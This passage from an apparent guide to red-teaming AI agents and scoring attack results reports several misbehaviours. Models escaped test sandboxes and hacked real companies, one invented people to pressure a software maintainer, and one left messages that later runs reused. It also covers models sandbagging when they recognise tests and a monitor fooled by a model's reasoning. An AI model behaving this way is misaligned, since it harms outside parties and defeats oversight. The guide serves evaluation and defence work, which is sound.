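| **Total** | | | **£8,040** |

The 12,000 rounds give each attacker model ten 15-round battles for each of the shop's 40 requests. Queries cost £1,400, or 17% of the total, and the rest pays for people's time. Halving the number of false alarms could therefore save about as much as halving the price of the attacker models.

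If each round costs £1 because the agent has to complete a long task, the two sets of attacks would cost £24,000 instead of £1,200. To save money, the shop should reduce the number of battles before it reduces the number of rounds in each, because Jain and colleagues' attackers almost never won in the first round.

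## Building realistic test environments for AI agents

Human and automated attacks both need a test environment where the agent can act. In a chat window, the furniture shop's model can only write about refunds, so a refusal there is poor evidence of what it would do with a payment tool. An agent does harm through its tools, and its permissions limit how much. The environment also needs the data the agent would read, such as delivery notes, because an attacker can hide instructions in them.

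Harm can also come from a combination of routine steps, such as looking up an address and then sending an email. Mistakes also persist, so an agent that deletes an order early in a task has to work with damaged records afterwards.

An agent's own account of what it did can be wrong, so a judge who reads only that account can miss damage the agent caused. The Decoder describes an experiment in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. When someone asked one agent to delete a confidential email, it wrecked its own email program and reported that the problem was fixed.

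### What a faithful environment contains

| Part | In the furniture shop | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A login with the same permissions as the real agent's | Extra permissions create failures that couldn't happen in the shop, and missing ones hide failures that could |
| Files | Thousands of invented orders, some with gaps and errors | A hidden instruction stands out among five tidy records |
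| Other users | Customers who change their minds, and staff who answer questions | Nobody can see whether the agent would mislead a person, or whether a person would stop it |
| Network services | Working copies of the payment, email and delivery systems | The agent gets an error message where the real one would succeed |
| Ordinary traffic | Honest refund requests that arrive alongside the attacks | The team can't measure how often a safeguard blocks honest customers |
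| Active defenders | Fraud staff who receive alerts and can suspend the agent | The test overstates what an attacker could do before someone noticed |

Builders can write small programs that imitate an email account or a bank. These programs need few resources to run and start every test in the same state, which makes models easier to compare. However, they usually offer only some of the real product's functions. Virtual machines that run real software resemble an office network more closely but take more work to set up and reset.

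A language model can also simulate the agent's environment, generating files, web pages and customers as the agent needs them. This makes new scenarios easy to create, although the model may contradict itself or write emails that don't sound like a person's. The agents in The Decoder's article dealt with real people, which is more realistic, but researchers can't reset 20 people to their initial state and repeat the experiment on another model.

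### From simulated offices to cyber ranges

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one of the best-known early environments, *AgentDojo*. It has 97 user tasks in four settings: office work, team messaging, travel booking and banking. They combined these tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security tests. For example, an agent might have to pay a bill that contains text telling it to send money elsewhere. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated bank, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what happened.

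In 2024, the models tested in AgentDojo solved fewer than 66% of its tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time. AgentDojo was a large improvement on testing with prompts alone, but its services are small imitations of real ones, it has no defenders, and its designers chose where the attacker's text appears.

A cyber range is a closed network of computers on which people or agents practise attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports AISI's tests of seven language models on two ranges it built for the purpose. One imitated a company network and required 32 steps to complete, and the other imitated an industrial control system and required seven. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus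 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22. Raising the token limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, so testing with a low limit can make a model look much less capable than it is. No model completed more than three steps on the industrial range.

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations from start to finish.

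These ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can link many steps together on a weakly defended network, but weak evidence that it could do so at a bank whose staff watch for intruders. Cheating can also make scores misleading, and AISI found it in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### When a model recognises a test

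Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better during a test, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also behave worse if it treats the simulation as harmless.

measured failure rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* is its failure rate in those runs, and *b* is its failure rate in the others, which should be closer to its rate in the real shop. Suppose *b* is 10% and the furniture shop's agent recognises 60% of the tests. The measured failure rate is 5.2% if the agent pays 2% of false refund claims when it recognises a test, and 22% if it treats the money as imaginary and pays 30% of them.

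The team can't recover the 10% by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish tests from real use to some degree when the researchers asked.

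In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had models distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones.

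AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The institute put the agent in a sandbox whose only outside link led to language models, and told it to learn all it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee who had deployed it, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. It also concluded that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation.

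Staff tried to hide the clues after each round of prompting, but the agent repeatedly found other routes to the same information. An agent processing a refund would probably search less hard, though one leaked name may still be enough to reveal that information. The experiment therefore shows what is possible rather than what usually happens.

Removing detail can also backfire because, as AISI points out, an empty environment is a clue that the model is being tested. Adding convincing detail has worked better. Souly and colleagues imitated how an AI company might use a coding agent internally, and none of the four models they tested could reliably distinguish the resulting transcripts from records of real use. However, they tested only one kind of job. The furniture shop takes a similar approach with its sandbox, which copies its own systems but uses invented customers.

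### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents compromised four services in total. OpenAI had assumed that its network restrictions would hold, but the models it was testing are good at finding ways past such restrictions.

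The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

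| Model | What it did | What the testers wrongly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the invented target's, and took user data | An invented name would lead only to an invented company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen login details to enter a security firm's database | Anything the model published would stay inside the exercise |
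| An internal research model | Searched for other targets when it couldn't reach its own, and broke into a company's application | A model that got stuck would have nowhere else to go |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to quit, and later broke into an outsider's machine | The command for giving up would work |

The more basic mistake was that nobody had checked whether the network was closed. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. According to Anthropic, the Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times, so a working way to quit might have prevented that incident even with the network open.

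Such failures can be too rare to appear in a short trial. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 100 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other cases as severe.

Before the incident at the UK's AISI, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted agents to be able to download tools, as a capable human attacker would. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

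AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

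AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet to fetch tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain what happened, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still didn't keep to them.

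Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent trials, which makes the percentage less precise than it looks. A test environment has to keep runs apart from one another as well as from the outside world.

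CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed one of its models had hacked another company. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had hacked three. In both cases, the assumption that a test would affect only the tester's own systems was wrong.

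### Did the models think it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had reasoned that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thought the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

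The researchers changed the evidence in records of the incidents and let the model continue from there. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real.

| Evidence added to the record | Share of re-runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
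| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A clear statement about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, while more realism had almost no effect. The model had treated a company as part of the exercise because it could reach that company from the exercise. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

Mythos 5 was more worrying. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same pattern in simulated copies of AISI's exercise. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would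 harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

A model that writes "this is only a simulation" before taking a harmful action in a sandbox may be making an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the action as important evidence of an alignment failure rather than dismissing it.

How often a model misbehaves in a simulation is harder to interpret than what it does. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Another language model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures. In every run where one of the two newer models did serious harm, its output had correctly described the environment as simulated. Some of the messages supposedly from humans were recognisably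 written by a language model.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that doesn't rely on a simulated environment. It gave several models the record of a real incident and had each take the next turn. On the Mythos 5 record, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But on the internal research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back. The method is also limited because each model had to continue from another model's actions and got only one turn. These results slightly favour the training explanation but don't rule out test awareness.

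The trend isn't the same at every company. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Realism and containment

The easiest way to prevent these incidents is to disconnect the test from everything else. Several security experts told Alspach that such "air-gapped" testing may now be essential for the models best at hacking. But real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic evaluation. The firm also says its evaluations usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check every connection.

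Realistic exercises can lead a model to mistake a real company for a simulated one, because they often include convincing company websites and staff. If the testers also say that everything is simulated, they give the model another reason to ignore signs of real people. A more honest prompt would name the systems the model may attack and tell it to stop if it reaches any others. Anthropic thinks such clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet.

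Such a prompt does little harm to a test of hacking ability, because the model can still attack the practice target. It is a bigger problem in a test of whether a model respects unstated limits. In either case, the model may not follow the prompt. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) now holds that an environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

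Testers can keep much of the realism in an offline environment by copying the parts of the internet that an agent needs, such as software libraries and documentation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company will no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

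These findings are a good reason to red team the sandbox before testing anything inside it. If the sandbox withstands the attacks, that is weaker evidence that it will contain a model more capable than the one that attacked it.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, has tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. AISI could resume most evaluations that week, though work remained.

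Anthropic has introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also hardened its environments and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is investigating the four incidents and has access to transcripts and staff.

A model's reasoning can mislead the monitor that watches it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But on the internal research model's record, the monitor depended on that model's own remarks about the harm it had caused. Running one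 monitor with the reasoning and another without it would therefore be safer than running only one of them.

### Checks for realism and safety

An environment needs to be realistic only in the ways that matter to the claim it supports.

| Claim | What the environment needs |
|---|---|
| The agent resists instructions hidden in delivery notes | The real agent's tools and permissions, full-length records, and attacks in every field an outsider can write in |
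| The agent rarely pays false refund claims | Honest and dishonest customers who behave like the shop's own |
| A model could take over a well-defended network | Defenders who respond to alarms |
| A model couldn't take over such a network | A generous budget of time and computation; defenders are optional, since they would only make the attack harder |
| A model stays within its limits when it gets stuck | A task with no permitted solution, and some evidence of whether the model noticed the test |

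The reliability of a test result also depends on what the judge examined. A payment log or a list of deleted files is better evidence of what the agent did than its final message. Testers who report on evaluation awareness should explain how they measured it, since a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

Before relying on a test's safety, a reader can check whether the testers did the following:

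- They tried to reach the outside world from every machine in the environment, instead of trusting a diagram or a sentence in the prompt.
- They checked that invented names, addresses and websites don't belong to anyone.
- They confirmed that someone could solve the task by the intended route, or made it impossible on purpose and gave the agent a working way to stop.
- They gave the agent only the permissions it needed, with passwords that expire quickly and that staff can cancel.
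- They erased everything between runs, so that one agent couldn't leave help for the next.
- They had somebody, or a reliable monitor, watching during the run, and had practised shutting it down.
- They repeated these checks when a more capable model arrived.

The furniture shop can do most of this in a few days. It should be especially careful with email, because if its copy of the customer records still contains real addresses, the agent could send a thousand invented refund notices to real people.

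## Scoring attacks and comparing results

After the tests, the furniture shop has thousands of records of what its agent did. It wants to know whether the new safeguards helped and whether another supplier's model would do better. Both questions involve comparing attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

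### What a success rate estimates

A success rate describes the attacks that somebody ran, but people usually quote it to support a broader claim, such as that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial, where volunteers stand in for future patients. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, the new treatment looks better. The comparison would be much less convincing if the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other.

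To pin down what a success rate is meant to estimate, they define a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criteria** are the rule that decides whether a reply to a given request counts as a failure of the system. This is the ideal rule, as an expert would apply it, and the judge only approximates it.
- **A distribution of goals** describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The base prompts are a sample from it.
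- **Conditions** cover the attacker's access, information, resources and other constraints.

The shop's description of a dishonest customer with one evening to spare mostly covers the conditions. A full threat model would also state how common each kind of false claim is and exactly what counts as paying a false claim.

The true success rate, α, is the chance that an attack on a randomly chosen goal succeeds under those conditions, according to the ideal rule. Comparing two measured rates makes sense if knowing both true rates exactly would answer the question (comparability) and each measured rate is a good estimate of its true rate (validity). Running more attacks makes a measured rate more precise but doesn't improve comparability or validity.

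Poor base prompts can make a measurement invalid before the attacks begin. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreaks. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were fine. Many prompts asked only whether the model *could* do something.

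Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. If a model fails on 80% of political prompts and 40% of prompts about crime, the political prompts may be stronger attacks. The comparison would be more meaningful if both sets were samples of what real users ask.

### One attempt or 392

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. GCG adds a machine-generated string to the request. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks each word, without changing the request.

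Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two success rates measure different things. For GCG, the researchers who reported the rates refined a string over 500 steps and then collected one reply to each request. For their own attack, they collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the judge ruled on that one. The 89% success rate for their own attack is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds.

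If each reply has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01) would count as broken with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 0.98, when K = 392. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 doesn't show it. A fairer test would try 392 of the strings GCG produced during optimization and count a request as answered if any of them worked.

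When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the rate for 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. Its success rate is 20% after either one attempt or 49. If it instead answers each request one time in five, the rate is still 20% after one attempt, but nearly 100% after 49. More random settings moved the model towards this second pattern.

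They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling. At least one of the 50 replies succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. But anyone who reports a success rate over many attempts should show that the attack beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

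The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. A customer in a chat window can keep trying for hours, while a fraudster may get the agent to read only one delivery note. A graph of the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts covers both cases. It is also less ambiguous than a label such as "Top-1", which some papers use for the share of requests on which at least one attack in a set succeeds, and others use for the success rate of the single best attack.

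### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can count a failed attack as a success or miss a real one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. For single attempts, the expected result is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it makes different mistakes on one system than on the other.

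| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For system A, 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. A buyer would choose A over B because of a difference in the judge, not the systems.

Real judges have this problem too. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judge often labeled one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, their attack's success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

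False positives matter most when real successes are rare. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 attack conversations to check three judges. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct, were 86%, 66% and 62%. The best judge had a false positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of violations. *ATTCK-R* estimates that these mistakes change the success rate by about 2.5 percentage points, but by the formula above, the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would be about 16%.

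Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the judge checks all 392 replies to a request and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the equation can be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

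α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. To use it, the team has people label a sample of replies and compares their labels with the judge's.

The correction fails when the judge barely distinguishes success from failure. If its TPR equals its FPR, the formula divides by zero. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR is 45%, a measured rate of 50% gives a corrected rate of 50%, but a measured rate of 52% gives 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. It also notes that reusing one model's error rates for another assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both, which was false for systems A and B.

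Even a good judge's error rates are estimates, so results corrected with them are uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), automatic scoring showed a gap of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. Correcting for the scorer's errors cut the gap to 3.2 points, with an uncertainty interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for corrected rates and a way to choose which replies people should label to narrow it.

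The formula can also give an impossible negative rate, which happens whenever the measured rate is below the FPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents carrying out transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the formula gave an estimate of zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch.

The furniture shop can avoid the formula by having people check some replies from the test itself. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 600 attempts. People check 60 of the flagged attempts and find that 40 really succeeded, then check 100 unflagged ones and find 2 successes that the judge missed. The estimated total is 90 × 40/60 + 510 × 2/100, or about 70 successes, a rate of 12% instead of the judge's 15%. The number missed is very uncertain, because finding 2 in 100 is compatible with anything from about 1 to 36 missed successes among the 510.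 If the decision depends on that number, the team should check more of the unflagged replies.

### How judges cope with attacked replies

Researchers usually validate a judge on a standard set of replies, where it may agree closely with people, but replies to attacks can look very different. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised judges on replies from four open-weight models, using five attack methods and 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

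Even when averaged, the judges' scores didn't clearly match people's ratings, and on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

These results probably understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge recognises. A judge that is right about only half of the other 100 is still 95% accurate overall. The weakness still matters because those 100 replies largely determine the success rate. It is less clear how much it inflates published rates, partly because the paper gives conflicting figures, 22%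 and 78%, for the share of labelled replies that were harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time. That set makes scores more reliable, but it leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, and attackers have no reason to avoid those harms.

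Attackers can also write text to mislead a judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attack techniques on language-model judges, along with eight defences. Several techniques, including one that supplies the judge with fake reasoning, worked consistently across tasks and models. An attacker model trained against a judge may learn such tricks by accident.

### Harmful-looking and usable replies

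Suppose a fraudster asks the shop's agent how to forge proof of a return, and the agent confidently lists ten steps, the third of which relies on a form that doesn't exist. The safeguard failed because the agent should have refused, but the fraudster still can't get a refund by following the steps.

Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored compliance, so they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. The paper also summarises research on whether such replies are useful. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that many apparent jailbreaks produced invented or useless instructions, and that judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that some models give deceptive answers that only sound harmful, which fools the judges.

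A team should therefore score compliance and usability separately. Compliance better measures whether a safeguard held. Usability shows what an attacker would gain, and scoring it requires a subject expert or a practical check, such as running the code in a sandbox.

### What zero failures shows

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

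p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. If people then use the system ten million times, that rate would mean 3,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but 10,000 trials are too few to show it.

The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only one in five, the bound becomes 3/(0.2 × 10,000), or 0.15%, which is up to 15,000 failures in ten million uses. Near-duplicate prompts also weaken the result because they aren't independent trials.

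Attackers break the more basic assumption that future use will resemble the test. If one wording in a million always defeats the safeguard, a test with 10,000 random wordings has about a 1% chance of including it. But an attacker can search for a wording that works, use it repeatedly and post it online. The failure rate then depends on how many people copy it. For deliberate attacks, the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is usually a better guide than the number of trials without a failure.

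### Forecasting rare failures

A pass-or-fail score treats a prompt that gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries much like one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to predict failures that a small test would miss. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, then look at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. After a mathematical transformation, these extreme values tend to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be:

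−ln(−ln p) ≈ c + d × ln n

Here *p* is the probability that the worst of *n* prompts gets a harmful reply, and the test results determine *c* and *d*. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 prompts does so once in 1,000 tries. The line predicts a harmful reply about once in 180 tries for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about once in 50 tries for the worst of 100,000.

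Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are imprecise, but a developer can use them to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem before release. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

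Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one harmful answer from the model's word probabilities. This takes little computing but misses other wordings of the same answer. A tester who can't see those probabilities has to collect many replies to each prompt. The forecasts also assume that later prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt to the model. The method is therefore better at predicting what happens when many people try similar things than what one inventive person will find.

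### Covert tests reported in November 2026

In November 2026, news organisations reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, had got leading chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. According to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026), the investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) concludes that all four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack.

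ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds details that affect how much the result shows.

| Detail | What GAO and ABC News report | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, with each platform randomly assigned to one | Little about other kinds of harm |
| Success criteria | Information sufficient to plan and execute an attack; GAO used research, surveillance and experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check it | Stronger evidence than a language-model judge's score, although GAO could check only what was safe to check |
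| Attempts | One run per platform, each under 12 hours | The failure is possible, but its frequency is unknown |
| Safeguards | Every platform refused, removed information or suspended an account; common techniques got past this | The attacker didn't need a rare method |
| Target | GAO withheld model details and didn't say which platform produced which result | Nobody can use the result to rank the platforms |
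| Baseline | The information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months | The claimed uplift is in speed |

One success in one run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. For an attack that could kill many people, it is still valuable to learn that a chatbot can help at all, and the expert checks make the evidence stronger than a transcript alone. The claim about speed needs more support, ideally from a comparison with people who did the same planning without AI. The tests took place in spring 2026, and all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since then.

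*How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result*, a blog post on the AI governance website Bureau of AI, complained that the public didn't know the prompts, the scoring criteria, who had judged the plans "viable" or whether anyone had rerun the tests. GAO's report and the news coverage answer some of these questions. GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts, because publishing them would help attackers. It shared its findings with the AI companies on request, which at least lets them try to reproduce the failures.

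### A reporting checklist

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously, and that it is often impossible to correct the figures later without detailed records. A team should therefore save every attempt and reply, and report the following:

- **Target:** the exact version, test dates, settings and tools, and which safeguards were on.
- **Attackers:** their skills, the hours they spent, what they could see, and any attacker model they used.
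- **Goals:** where the base prompts came from, how many are distinct, and whether answering them would really cause harm. Say whether anyone tuned the attacks on the same prompts.
- **Success rule:** the written criteria, with examples of borderline cases and the date the team agreed them. Give separate results for compliance and usability.
- **Attempts:** the number allowed per goal, the rule for stopping, and the success rate after one attempt as well as after many. Include the result of sending the plain request equally often.
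- **Judge:** its true and false positive rates for each target and each attack method, and how many human labels they rest on. Say how often the people who labelled the replies disagreed.
- **Results:** counts as well as percentages, with confidence intervals, and both the measured and the corrected rates. If there were no failures, give the upper bound.
- **Comparisons:** the same attacks on an unprotected version, the share of harmless requests that the system refused, and, for any claim about uplift, what people achieved without the model.
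- **Withheld material:** what the team kept private, why, and which outsiders have seen it.
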